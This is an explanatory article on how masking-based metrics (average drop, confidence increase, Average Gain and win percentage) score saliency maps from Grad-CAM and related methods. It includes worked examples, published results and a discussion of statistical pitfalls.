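# Win-rate and confidence-increase metrics for comparing visual explanation methods, and what they can and cannot show

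## How masking an image is used to score a saliency map

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures such as ImageNet. Given a photograph of a boxer dog on a lawn, a network might assign 0.80 to "boxer", 0.12 to "bulldog" and spread the rest across the other classes. The 0.80 is its confidence in "boxer". The probabilities don't show whether that confidence came from the dog's face, its collar or the grass.

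A saliency map is a grid of weights over an image, high where some method has calculated that the pixels mattered to a classifier's score for a given class and low elsewhere. It is usually viewed as a heat map laid over the image. There are dozens of methods for producing these maps, and two of them can give quite different results for the same image and the same network. Users therefore have to choose a method, and anyone who proposes a new one has to show that it is better than the existing ones. A popular way to compare methods is to darken the parts of the image that each map marks as unimportant, run the classifier again and measure how much of its original confidence remains.

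Masking is meant to test a saliency map's faithfulness, which is how accurately the map shows what the classifier used. Faithfulness is different from trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on the classifier. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list trust among the benefits of explaining a model, but they also warn that explanations computed after training, as all the maps discussed here are, may not reflect the true rationale for a prediction. Even a perfectly faithful map need not increase trust. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of one large family of methods, mentions that a faithful map can expose a shortcut that people would not want the model to take.

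### Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

The scores were developed in work on two methods from that family. Both methods apply to convolutional networks, which slide many small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid recording where in the image the filter's pattern appears. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns are things like object parts, and the grid is small (14×14 cells in the VGG-16 network). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines this layer's feature maps into a single saliency map. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell, which is how much the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight, multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative cells to zero, since those probably belong to other classes.

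Grad-CAM++, which Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, put forward as an improvement, changes only how the weights come about. With S for the class score, A for the value of a cell in feature map k, and Z for the number of cells, the two rules are:

Grad-CAM: weight of map k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂A

Grad-CAM++: weight of map k = Σ α × max(0, ∂S/∂A)

Grad-CAM averages all the gradients, while Grad-CAM++ takes a weighted sum of the positive ones, with a separate coefficient α for each cell. In the paper's motivating toy example, the grid has 80 cells and three feature maps respond to three parts of an object. One map lights up 15 cells, one 4 and one 2, with a gradient of 1 in every lit cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part nearly disappears from the saliency map. The coefficients in Grad-CAM++ cancel the difference in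 size, and all three parts come out equally bright. In a real network, the coefficients come from second and third derivatives of the class score, which still need only one backward pass. The claimed practical benefit is that Grad-CAM++ highlights all the dogs in a picture with several dogs, or the whole body of a snake, where Grad-CAM tends to highlight only a part.

### From a map to a score

Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed a way to measure whether this was an improvement. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2018. Until then, researchers had mostly judged maps by asking people or by checking whether the bright area fell inside a bounding box drawn around the object. Chattopadhyay and colleagues objected that such judgements "need not correlate with the actual factors responsible for the network's decision". If a network recognises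 boats mainly by the water around them, for example, a faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly both with human judges and on the bounding-box test. A map that highlighted the hull would score well on both, even though it misrepresented how the network made its decision.

Their alternative puts the question to the network itself. For one image and one method, it goes like this:

1. Run the classifier on the full image. Note the class it predicts and its confidence in that class, Y. Compute the saliency map for the same class.
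2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, typically from 14×14 to 224×224. The usual technique is bilinear interpolation, which fills the new cells with blends of their neighbours and leaves the map smooth and rather blurry.
3. Rescale the weights so that they run from 0 to 1. (Later papers spell this step out; the original description of the scores does not mention it.)
4. Multiply the map into the image, pixel by pixel. A pixel with weight 1 stays as it was, a pixel with weight 0 turns black, and a pixel with weight 0.4 keeps 40% of its brightness. The result is the masked image, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the explanation map.
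5. Run the same classifier, unchanged, on the masked image. Note its confidence in the class from step 1, even if some other class now comes out on top. Call this O.

The next step is to compare O with Y. If the dog's face produced the 0.80, O should stay close to 0.80 when the map keeps the face, and fall sharply when it keeps the lawn and darkens the dog. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected some loss from either method, because masking removes context, but predicted a smaller loss for Grad-CAM++. They wrote that a good map may retain "the object or the context", so keeping the water would count in a map's favour for the boat recogniser. The procedure also needs no human judges or hand-drawn boxes, which probably explains much of its popularity.

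The paper derives three scores from Y and O. The first, average drop, is an average. The other two count images: confidence increase is the percentage of images on which O is greater than Y, and win percentage is the percentage on which confidence is higher for one method's masked image than for a rival's. The paper assessed trust in a separate study, in which people voted for the map they preferred.

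### Average drop

Average drop measures the share of its original confidence that the classifier loses. The paper's own example is a network with confidence 0.8 on the full image and 0.4 on the masked one. The drop is 0.4 out of 0.8, or 50%. Over N images,

average drop = (100/N) × Σ max(0, Y − O) / Y

and lower is better. (The formula as printed in the original leaves out the division by N, although the text next to it describes an average. More recent papers, such as *Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection* (2026), write the division out.)

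The loss is relative to Y, so a fall of 0.10 counts as an 11% drop when the classifier's confidence started at 0.90 and a 25% drop when it started at 0.40. The max(0, …) term sets the drop to zero for any image whose masked version gets *more* confidence than the full one, so a gain on one image, however large, cannot offset a loss on another.

A small made-up data set shows the arithmetic. Methods A and B have each drawn a map for the same six images, and the classifier has returned these confidences:

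| Image | Y | O, method A | O, method B | Drop, A | Drop, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 5.0% | 0% |
| Mean | | | | 21.0% | 8.0% |

B has a much lower average drop than A, but nearly all of the difference comes from image 5, where A's map must have hidden whatever the classifier needed. Without that image, A has the slightly lower average, at 7.2% to B's 7.6%. A single image would not affect the average this much in a test on thousands, but a minority of images with very large drops still could. The average alone doesn't show whether a method is slightly worse on every image or fine on most and very poor on a few.

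Grad-CAM++ scored better than Grad-CAM on average drop in all the original experiments, but by very different margins. With VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation images, the drop was 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM. The gap was about 35 percentage points on a set of 3,000 sports videos (59.79% against 95.26%), but only about 1.5 points on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a more accurate network (28.90% against 30.36%). This spread suggests that the score depends heavily on the classifier as well as on the map. Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed that drops were lowest for the most accurate of their three image networks and highest for the least accurate, so a 30% drop means little without knowing which network produced it.

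They also used average drop to defend keeping only the positive gradients in Grad-CAM++. When they included negative gradients, average drop on Pascal VOC, another standard image collection, rose from 19.53% to 32.43%, which is worse than plain Grad-CAM's 28.54%. This result supports their choice, provided that average drop tracks faithfulness.

### The scores in current use

Nearly a decade later, these scores are routine. *DD-CAM* (2026) includes average drop and confidence increase among six "standard" measures of faithfulness. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) uses both to argue that its new method outperforms older ones on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches.

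Some researchers apply these metrics to a single step of the procedure. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that enlarges a network's coarse feature maps using the original photograph as a guide. One test drew Grad-CAM maps for 2,000 ImageNet photographs that a vision transformer had classified correctly. The masking was slightly different, keeping every pixel with a positive weight at full brightness and turning the rest black. The average drop was 19.0% with ordinary bilinear enlargement and 17.4% with JAFAR. Rival enlargers ranged from 8.5% for SAPA to 66.9% for LiFT, whose maps Couairon and colleagues judged not to be meaningful in this setting. Changing the enlarger therefore moved the score by as much as 58 points, with the classifier and the rule for weighting the feature maps held fixed. SAPA's drop was about half of JAFAR's, but JAFAR came first on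 a composite score that combines average drop with two other measures.

Other users only need to choose an explanation method, not develop one. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, describe a very small network for cheap phones that diagnoses diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. Because they photographed their plants against a uniform background, the network might have learned something about the background instead of the disease, and they used heat maps to argue that it had not. Over 200 test images, average drop was 41.52% for Grad-CAM and 61.62% for Grad-CAM++. Confidence increased for one image (0.50%) with Grad-CAM and for none with Grad-CAM++. They chose Grad-CAM for their illustrations partly because of these figures.

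The evidence for that choice is weaker than the 20-point gap makes it look. Mandal and colleagues also ran a test that removes the highlighted pixels first and tracks how quickly confidence falls. Grad-CAM++ did slightly better on it (0.340 against 0.356, where lower is better), but removing pixels in random order scored better than both, at 0.225. They discounted this result because a leaf fills most of the frame, so plenty of diseased tissue remains after a small patch is removed. They may well be right, but they don't report the average drop for a random map, so we can't tell how much of the 41.52% an uninformative map would have matched.

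*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports the same order, with a starker difference. Grad-CAM did better on every measure, and the average drop for Grad-CAM++ was 97.40%, meaning that masking removed almost all of the classifier's confidence. Both results reverse the original finding that Grad-CAM++ is the more faithful method. The sign-language paper suggests that Grad-CAM++ drew sharper, sparser maps on this network, so masking removed context that the network was using. Grad-CAM++ also drew the more compact maps on the plant network. In the 2017 experiments, where Grad-CAM++ did better, its maps covered more of the object than Grad-CAM's did.

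## The share of images on which masking raises confidence

Average drop sets every rise in confidence to zero, so it can't show how often masking helps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted those cases in a separate score:

confidence increase = (100/N) × (number of images with O > Y)

Higher is scored as better, and a tie doesn't count. Other papers call the same score Average Increase, AI, IC or PIC.

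In the made-up data set of six images, method A raises confidence only on image 3, from 0.60 to 0.63, so it scores 1/6, or 16.7%. Method B raises it on image 3 (0.60 to 0.61) and image 6 (0.40 to 0.42), so it scores 2/6, or 33.3%.

The formula varies a little between papers. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) prints a sign function where the original has a count, so a rise adds 1 and a fall subtracts 1. Taken literally, this version would give A a score of −66.7% and B a score of −33.3%. The order of the methods stays the same, but these scores are not comparable with the usual percentages.

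Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected that hiding part of an image could raise the classifier's confidence, "especially when the context is distracting". Suppose a boxer dog is sitting next to a tennis ball, and the classifier gives 0.60 to "boxer" and 0.30 to "tennis ball". A map for "boxer" should be dark over the ball, so masking removes the ball, and confidence in "boxer" might rise to 0.85. *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2024) similarly interprets the score as a measure of whether the map has removed unnecessary information and, with it, noise. This interpretation works if distractors cause most of the rises, but confidence can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the map.

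### What can make confidence rise

A hidden distractor is evidence in the map's favor, since the map correctly left out something that lowered the model's confidence in the class. It is weaker evidence about what the map kept. A map that showed the dog and half the lawn would get the same credit as one that showed only the dog, provided both hid the ball.

The number of distractors that masking can hide also depends on the photographs. The plant pictures that Mandal and colleagues used had plain backgrounds, with so little to distract the network that even an excellent map might have scored close to zero. No one knows what a perfectly faithful map would score on a given data set, so although a higher score is considered better, there is no fixed target to compare it with.

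Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, give a rough idea of how often an object's surroundings lower the network's confidence. They used the bounding box around the object as a saliency map, so the VGG-16 network received only the part of the image inside the box. Confidence rose on 9.2% of ImageNet images. When they hid the box and kept the rest, it rose on 16.3%. They also split the Grad-CAM maps along the edge of the box. The part inside the box raised confidence on 8.4% of images and the part outside it on 19.4%, compared with 40.4% for the whole map.

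The distractor explanation does not easily account for these numbers. Zhang and colleagues point out that networks use context as well as the object, which can explain why some confidence remains when the object is removed, but not why confidence would increase. Either something inside the box counted against the class, or the increase had another cause. Size may be part of the answer, because cutting out a small object leaves most of the photograph unchanged. The hard edges of the box may also affect the network in ways that a smooth map would not.

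Confidence can also rise because of how a classifier calculates probabilities. The network first computes a raw score S for each class, and then usually converts the scores with the softmax function:

confidence in class c = exp(S of class c) / Σ exp(S of class k), summed over all classes k

Every class's score appears in the denominator, so confidence in "boxer" can rise because the score for "bulldog" fell. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. The table shows four possible effects of masking on an image where both classes start with a score of 2, so the target class starts with a confidence of 0.50.

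| Effect of masking | Target's score | Rival's score | Confidence in target | Counts as an increase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides evidence for the rival only | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Hides evidence for both, more of it the rival's | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Changes almost nothing | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.505 | Yes |
| Raises both scores, the rival's more | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.27 | No |

In the second row, the target's score fell from 2 to 1.5, but its confidence rose from 0.50 to about 0.82 because the rival's score fell more. This only partly supports the map, which hid a region that favoured the rival but also hid some of the evidence for the target. In the fourth row, the target's score rose but its confidence fell. Recording the raw scores as well as the probabilities makes it possible to tell these cases apart, whereas the confidence increase alone can't separate the first three rows.

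The third row is a particular problem for maps that are bright nearly everywhere. Masking then barely changes the image, so confidence changes only slightly and is about as likely to rise as to fall. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) tested a deliberately uninformative map that hides only a corner of the image. Confidence rose on 42% to 48% of the ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. Such rises are not evidence for a map, and a method that scores 45% may have hidden many distractors or hardly anything.

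Finally, the classifier may be overconfident about an unfamiliar input. A mostly black photograph is unlike the training images, but softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the listed classes, with no option for "none of these". If "boxer" happens to get 0.95, up from a lower score on the unmasked photograph, the image counts as an increase, but a rise caused by the classifier's reaction to the blackness wouldn't support the map either.

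It is hard to guard against both of these last problems at once. *Integrated Grad-CAM* keeps only the 15% of pixels that the map ranks highest, which rules out masks that change almost nothing but hides 85% of every test image.

### The ceiling, and why the rate depends on the classifier

Whether an image counts as an increase also depends on the classifier's starting confidence. Suppose a good mask removes the distracting background from each of two photographs, and the classifier gives both masked images 0.95. If the first photograph started at 0.40 and the second at 0.99, only the first counts as an increase, even though the maps could be equally good. The second needed a score above 0.99 to count.

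Because of this ceiling effect, the same maps would tend to produce fewer increases on a data set where the classifier's confidence is almost always near 1 than on one where it is often lower. An increase is still possible at 0.99, since even tiny rises count. The ceiling matters most when masking changes confidence by a lot.

The classifier can affect the confidence-increase rate more than the choice of method does. Poppi and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with six networks. Confidence rose on 5.92% of images with VGG-16, 24.27% with ResNet-50 and 36.37% with ResNeXt-101. Masking also did much less damage to ResNeXt-101, with an average drop of 24.12% compared with 66.42% for VGG-16. A method will produce more increases on a network that handles partly darkened images well, whether or not the maps are any better. The ceiling on confidence can't be the main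 reason for this pattern, because ResNeXt-101 is the most accurate of the three and probably the most confident, so the ceiling should have lowered its rate.

The rate also changes with the data set. For Grad-CAM++, Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported 17.05% on ImageNet but 6.68% on sports videos, although the videos also required a different network. *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) gives a closer comparison because it applies Grad-CAM to ResNet-50 on both of its data sets. The rate was 27.88% on the everyday objects of PASCAL VOC 2012 and 45.81% on CUB-200-2011, which contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird. A classifier that has to separate similar birds may well start out less confident, which would leave more room for a rise, but the published figures don't include the starting confidences needed to check this.

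Even the ranking of methods can change from one dataset to another. In *Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI*, Tjoa, Khok and colleagues measured how much different heat maps raised the probability of the correct class. The Saliency method did best on ImageNet, while Deconvolution did best on chest X-rays used to detect pneumonia. Comparing confidence increases therefore requires using the same classifier and images for every method.

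### Average Gain

The score counts rises in confidence regardless of their size, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.61 counts as much as one from 0.40 to 0.95. Poppi and colleagues call the score "too discrete" for this reason. In the six-image example, B's lead over A comes from two rises, of 0.01 and 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues proposed Average Gain to supplement average drop and confidence increase, because an uninformative map can do well on both. Its formula, as Torres Figueroa and Couairon and colleagues print it, is

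Average Gain = (100/N) × Σ max(0, O − Y) / (1 − Y)

The denominator, 1 − Y, is the room left for confidence to rise. DEEL's *Average Gain*, a documentation page for the Xplique software library, calls it the "remaining headroom". Average Gain is the counterpart of average drop and measures the share of the missing confidence that the classifier gains. Rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and from 0.99 to 0.995 each use half of the available room, so each contributes 50%. The scores have to be probabilities, because raw scores can exceed 1, which would make the denominator negative.

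For the six images, the calculation is:

- Method A gains 0.03 on image 3, where the headroom is 0.40. That is 7.5% for one image and 0% for the other five, so its Average Gain is 1.25%.
- Method B gains 0.01 on image 3 (2.5% of the headroom) and 0.02 on image 6, where the headroom is 0.60 (3.3%). Its Average Gain is about 0.97%.

B raises confidence on twice as many images as A, but A has the higher Average Gain. Both methods gained 0.03 in total, so A's lead is fragile and comes entirely from the denominator, which gives more weight to gains on images where confidence has less room to rise.

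Dividing by Y instead of 1 − Y changes which method scores higher. Sicre, who co-wrote *Opti-CAM*, prints the formula with Y as the denominator in the slides *Visual interpretability* (2023). That version gives A 0.83% and B 1.11%, which puts B ahead again. It is probably a slip carried over from the formula for average drop, since later slides by Torres Figueroa, another co-author, use 1 − Y. Anyone comparing published figures should still check which formula produced them.

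With 1 − Y in the denominator, no image can contribute more than 100%, so Average Gain can never be larger than confidence increase. One result in *Opti-CAM* exceeds this limit. For Grad-CAM++ on the vision transformer ViT-B, Zhang and colleagues report an Average Gain of 1.5% and a confidence increase of 1.0%. Either one of the two numbers is wrong or the calculation differed from the formula.

Reversals also occur in real tests. On PASCAL VOC 2012 with ResNet-50, Torres Figueroa compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by the class's confidence when that map masks the image. Score-CAM had a higher confidence increase than Grad-CAM (36.41% versus 27.88%) but a lower Average Gain (6.76% versus 9.68%). Dividing Average Gain by confidence increase gives the average rise among the images where confidence rose. Score-CAM raised confidence on more images, but its average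 rise was about 19% of the headroom, compared with 35% for Grad-CAM.

Average Gain largely solves the problem of masks that change almost nothing, because it takes into account the size of each increase in confidence. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on ResNet-50, the map that hides only a corner raised confidence on slightly more images than Grad-CAM did (46.0% against 44.4%), but its Average Gain was 1.6%, compared with 17.6% for Grad-CAM.

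Dividing by the headroom also corrects for the ceiling, but it exaggerates small rises near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.999 to 0.9995 counts as much as one from 0.40 to 0.70, although the first may be only noise. Average Gain also ignores every loss. In the example, A's very large loss on image 5 does not lower its score, so A scores higher on Average Gain despite its much worse average drop. Average Gain and average drop therefore need to be read together.

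Like the count, Average Gain doesn't show why confidence rose. In the softmax example, the rise from 0.50 to 0.82 counts as a gain of 64% of the headroom, even though the target's own score fell. More extreme overconfidence on a mostly black image would produce a larger gain.

Opti-CAM presents a method of the same name for drawing maps. Like Grad-CAM, the method adds up weighted feature maps, but it repeatedly adjusts the weights for each image to maximize the masked image's raw score for the class. With VGG-16, its maps raised confidence on 92.7% of ImageNet images and had an Average Gain of 71.2%. Among the older methods, Score-CAM had the highest Average Gain, at 15.6%.

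Sicre notes on the slides that average drop, Average Gain and confidence increase are aligned with what Opti-CAM optimises. The method should therefore score well if the optimisation works, so high scores aren't independent evidence that its maps are faithful. It is also hard to believe that 92.7% of ImageNet photographs contain a distractor, when showing the same network only the object raised its confidence on just 9.2%. The search for better weights probably found masks that raise confidence in any way possible, including ways unrelated to how the network classified the original photograph.

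## The share of images on which one method beats another

Average drop and confidence increase give each method a score of its own. Win percentage, or win rate, compares two methods directly, one image at a time. For methods A and B, the formula is

win percentage of A = (100/N) × (number of images on which A's O is greater than B's O)

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe a win as the smaller fall in confidence. This is equivalent to keeping more confidence on the masked image, because both methods start from the same full-image confidence, Y. The equivalence holds whether the fall is measured in absolute terms or as a share of Y.

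In the made-up data set of six images, A keeps more confidence on images 1 to 4 and B on images 5 and 6. A therefore wins by 66.7% to 33.3%, even though B has the better average drop (8.0% against 21.0%) and the better confidence increase (33.3% against 16.7%). This happens because win percentage gives every image the same weight, whatever the margin. A's four wins are by 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, while B's two are by 0.72 and 0.04.

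Ignoring the margins can be reasonable. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, warns that when researchers average a learning algorithm's scores over many data sets, a total failure on one can outweigh fair results on most of the others. He adds that the average means little if scores on different data sets aren't comparable. Counting wins avoids both problems. Image 5 is an example of the first, with images in place of data sets.

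Whether to discount one very bad map depends on what the maps are for. Someone who wants to know which method usually keeps more confidence can go by the win rate, but someone checking a medical classifier would probably care more about a map that hid nearly everything the classifier needed.

The definition also leaves open whether win percentage sets every rise to zero, as average drop does. If it does, image 3 becomes a tie, and the result is three wins for A, two for B and one tie. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't mention which version they used. Comparing the O values directly keeps more information, since it still distinguishes a large rise from a small one.

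Confidence increase is itself a win percentage, measured against the unmasked image. A map with weight 1 everywhere hides nothing, so its O equals Y, and any method that beats it on an image has raised confidence on that image. Both counts therefore share the weakness of ignoring the size of a win. Such a map would also beat most methods easily. Grad-CAM++ raised VGG-16's confidence on 17.05% of ImageNet images, so the map would have won on up to 82.95% of them.

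### The scores in the Grad-CAM++ experiments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported all three scores for eight comparisons with Grad-CAM. Six cover three image networks on two collections of photographs, and one covers a video network on 3,000 clips from the Sports-1M collection. The eighth tests the variant of Grad-CAM++ that also uses negative gradients. Each cell gives the percentage for Grad-CAM++ (or the variant) first and for Grad-CAM second.

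| Network and data | Average drop | Confidence increase | Win percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 36.84 / 46.56 | 17.05 / 13.42 | 70.72 / 29.28 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 62.75 / 82.86 | 8.24 / 3.16 | 86.56 / 13.44 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.90 / 30.36 | 22.16 / 22.11 | 60.51 / 39.49 |
| VGG-16, PASCAL VOC | 19.53 / 28.54 | 18.96 / 21.43 | 61.47 / 39.44 |
| AlexNet, PASCAL VOC | 29.16 / 45.82 | 19.76 / 14.38 | 72.79 / 27.21 |
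| ResNet-50, PASCAL VOC | 16.19 / 20.86 | 19.52 / 21.99 | 58.61 / 41.39 |
| C3D, Sports-1M video | 59.79 / 95.26 | 6.68 / 0.84 | 94.09 / 5.91 |
| VGG-16, PASCAL VOC, variant | 32.43 / 28.54 | 19.12 / 21.43 | 26.09 / 73.91 |

The full method leads on average drop and win percentage in all seven of its comparisons. It leads on confidence increase in only five, and one of those leads is 0.05 percentage points.

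That tiny lead is for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The two methods' maps have nearly equal confidence increase there and differ by 1.46 points in average drop, but Grad-CAM++ wins on 60.51% of images. A reader who saw only the win rate would think Grad-CAM++ was clearly better on this network.

A rough calculation shows how small the margins might be. Suppose that every win, by either method, reduced the drop by the same amount, m. The gap in average drop would then be the difference between the two win shares multiplied by m:

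1.46 = (0.6051 − 0.3949) × m, so m ≈ 7 points

The same calculation for ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC gives about 27 points, although the win percentage is slightly lower (58.61%). The actual margins can't all be equal, and Grad-CAM++ may have won often by very little and lost rarely by a lot, or the reverse. The published figures don't show which. But two nearly identical win percentages can evidently go with very different gaps in average drop.

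The highest win percentages come from the comparisons in which Grad-CAM did worst. A method can win nearly every comparison and still hide most of the information the network used. On the sports videos, for example, Grad-CAM++ won 94.09% of the time, even though masking the clips with its own explanations cut the network's confidence by well over half on average.

On PASCAL VOC, confidence increase favours Grad-CAM over Grad-CAM++ with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, each time by 2.47 points, or about 62 of the 2,510 images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the VGG-16 results support the superior performance of Grad-CAM++, and that the results for the other networks follow a similar trend. Two of the three scores support this, but confidence increase contradicts it.

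The disagreement arises because Grad-CAM's maps raised confidence slightly more often than Grad-CAM++'s, but lowered it more on average when they failed to raise it. Dividing average drop by the share of images on which confidence did not rise gives the average loss on those images. With VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC, this loss was about 24% for Grad-CAM++ and 36% for Grad-CAM.

*Cluster-CAM* (2023) reports the opposite combination, with Grad-CAM++ scoring slightly worse than Grad-CAM on average drop (18.44% against 17.94%) and slightly better on confidence increase (19.75% against 19.15%). Both gaps are too small to mean much, but a paper that reported only one score could have ranked either method first, depending on which score it chose.

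The metrics diverge most for the variant. It lost to Grad-CAM on nearly three quarters of the images, consistent with its poor average drop. But it raised confidence on 19.12% of images, compared with 18.96% for the full method, a difference of about four images. By confidence increase alone, the rule about positive gradients made almost no difference.

Agreement between the three scores is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because all three are calculated from the same Y and O values. Anything that distorts O, such as the network's reaction to large black areas, can shift all three in the same direction.

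### Ties

Two softmax probabilities rarely match to the last decimal place, but ties do happen. Two methods may draw the same map for an image, or software may round the probabilities before comparing them. Setting all rises to zero creates more ties, as image 3 showed. The treatment of ties can change the result considerably. With three wins for A, two for B and one tie, there are at least four ways to report the outcome:

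| Treatment of the tied image | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it for neither method | 50.0% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Leave it out of N | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Split it evenly | 58.3% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Count it for both methods | 66.7% | 50.0% | 116.7% |

Demšar recommends splitting ties evenly when testing for a difference, because a tie is evidence that the two methods are equally good. Leaving ties out discards that evidence. If A wins 6 images, B wins 4 and the other 990 are ties, leaving out the ties gives A a win rate of 60%, even though the methods tied on 99% of the images.

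Chattopadhyay and colleagues give no rule for ties. Seven of their eight pairs of win percentages add up to exactly 100, which would happen if there were no ties, if ties were split or left out, or if one figure was calculated by subtracting the other from 100. The exception is VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC, where 61.47% and 39.44% add up to 100.91%, or about 23 wins too many across 2,510 images. Counting ties as wins for both methods could explain the excess, but the variant's figures, from the same network and images, add up to 100. A misprint is at least as likely, and the discrepancy is too small to change which method won.

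When ties count for neither method, a method can win on fewer than half the images and still beat its rival. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score falls without it. In the appendix to their paper on the method, Desai and Ramaswamy report that it beat Grad-CAM by 40.06% to 34.75% on ResNet-50, with neither winning on about a quarter of the images. The 40.06% would be misleading without Grad-CAM's figure. In *SS-CAM*, Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) report win rates of 49.8% and 47.8% for two versions of their method against Score-CAM but give no figure for Score-CAM, so it isn't clear that either version lost.

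### The choice of rival

An average drop of 30% describes one method on one network and set of images. A win percentage of 70% also depends on the competing method, and can be high simply because that method is weak. If two new methods beat different rivals on 70% and 60% of images, those percentages don't show which new method is better.

Chaining comparisons doesn't help much either. Suppose A beats B on 70% of images and B beats C on 60%. Both must happen on at least 30% of images, and on those A also beats C. On the rest, the order of A and C could go either way, so A's win rate against C could be anything from 30% to 100%. A paper that compares its method only with Grad-CAM++ therefore can't claim that the method also beats Grad-CAM just because Grad-CAM++ usually does.

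Win percentages can even go round in a circle. Suppose three methods leave the classifier with these confidences on three images:

| Image | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | C, A, B |

A beats B on images 1 and 3, B beats C on images 1 and 2, and C beats A on images 2 and 3. Each method beats the next on two of the three images, so none of them is the best. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. Averages can't produce such a cycle because they give each method a single number, and here all three methods average 0.60. Confidence increase can't produce one either, because it compares every method with the same baseline, the unmasked image.

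Circles may be rare in real tests, where one method often beats another for the same reason on most images. But many papers compare only their own method with each of the older ones, which would not reveal a circle among the older methods.

Another way to compare several methods is to count the winner on each image. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, 2021) did this with four methods on networks that analyse faces. It reversed the usual test by darkening the highlighted parts of the face, so the method that caused the greatest fall in confidence won the image. It also gave the four maps for each image the same total weight, so that no method could win just by darkening more of the picture. The four shares add up to 100%, so an even result is 25% each, and a method could come first with 30%.

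Counting only the method that comes first on each image prevents circular rankings, but it can split wins between similar methods. Suppose A beats B on 60 of 100 images and loses on the other 40. C, a slightly altered copy of A, is then added and has the same results against B on every image. If A and C each come first on 30 of those 60 images, the shares are 30% for A, 30% for C and 40% for B. B now has the largest share, although A and C each beat it on 60 of the 100 images. This could matter for saliency maps because many of the methods are small modifications of Grad-CAM.

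Average ranks are less sensitive to this problem. The method with the most confidence on an image gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. In the example, B is first on 40 images and third on 60, so its average rank is 2.2, while A and C average 1.9 each. In the circular example, all three methods average 2. The Friedman test, which Demšar recommends for comparing more than two methods, tests whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.

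### Whether the difference could be chance

Even two equally good methods would rarely split 100 images exactly 50 to 50. The sign test asks how often chance alone would produce a result as lopsided as the observed one. It treats each image as a coin toss, so that the number of wins has an average of N/2 and a standard deviation of √N/2. With 100 images, those are 50 and 5. Sixty wins are two standard deviations above the average, and the exact probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is about 0.057. This is the p-value, and it narrowly misses the customary threshold of 0.05. (The shortcut formula that Demšar gives, N/2 + 1.96 × √N/2, sets the bar at 59.8 wins, so 60 would just pass. The exact calculation is safer for borderline results.)

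A smaller margin can be statistically significant on a larger test set. Grad-CAM++ won on 58.61% of the 2,510 PASCAL VOC images with ResNet-50, a lower share than 60 in 100. But that is 1,471 wins, where chance predicts 1,255 with a standard deviation of 25. The result is more than eight standard deviations from an even split, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a win percentage of 50.44% would be enough to pass the 0.05 threshold.

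With so many images, the sign test will detect almost any consistent difference, however small. Grad-CAM++ could have passed it by keeping 0.001 more confidence on most of its 1,471 winning images. Such a difference would probably show up again on new photographs of the same kind, but it might have no practical importance. The test also can't show that keeping more confidence makes a map more faithful.

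The calculation is valid only if the images are independent. Several photographs of the same plant, or clips from the same football match, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated images. The conclusion also applies only to the network tested, because testing more images on it doesn't show how the methods would perform on another network.

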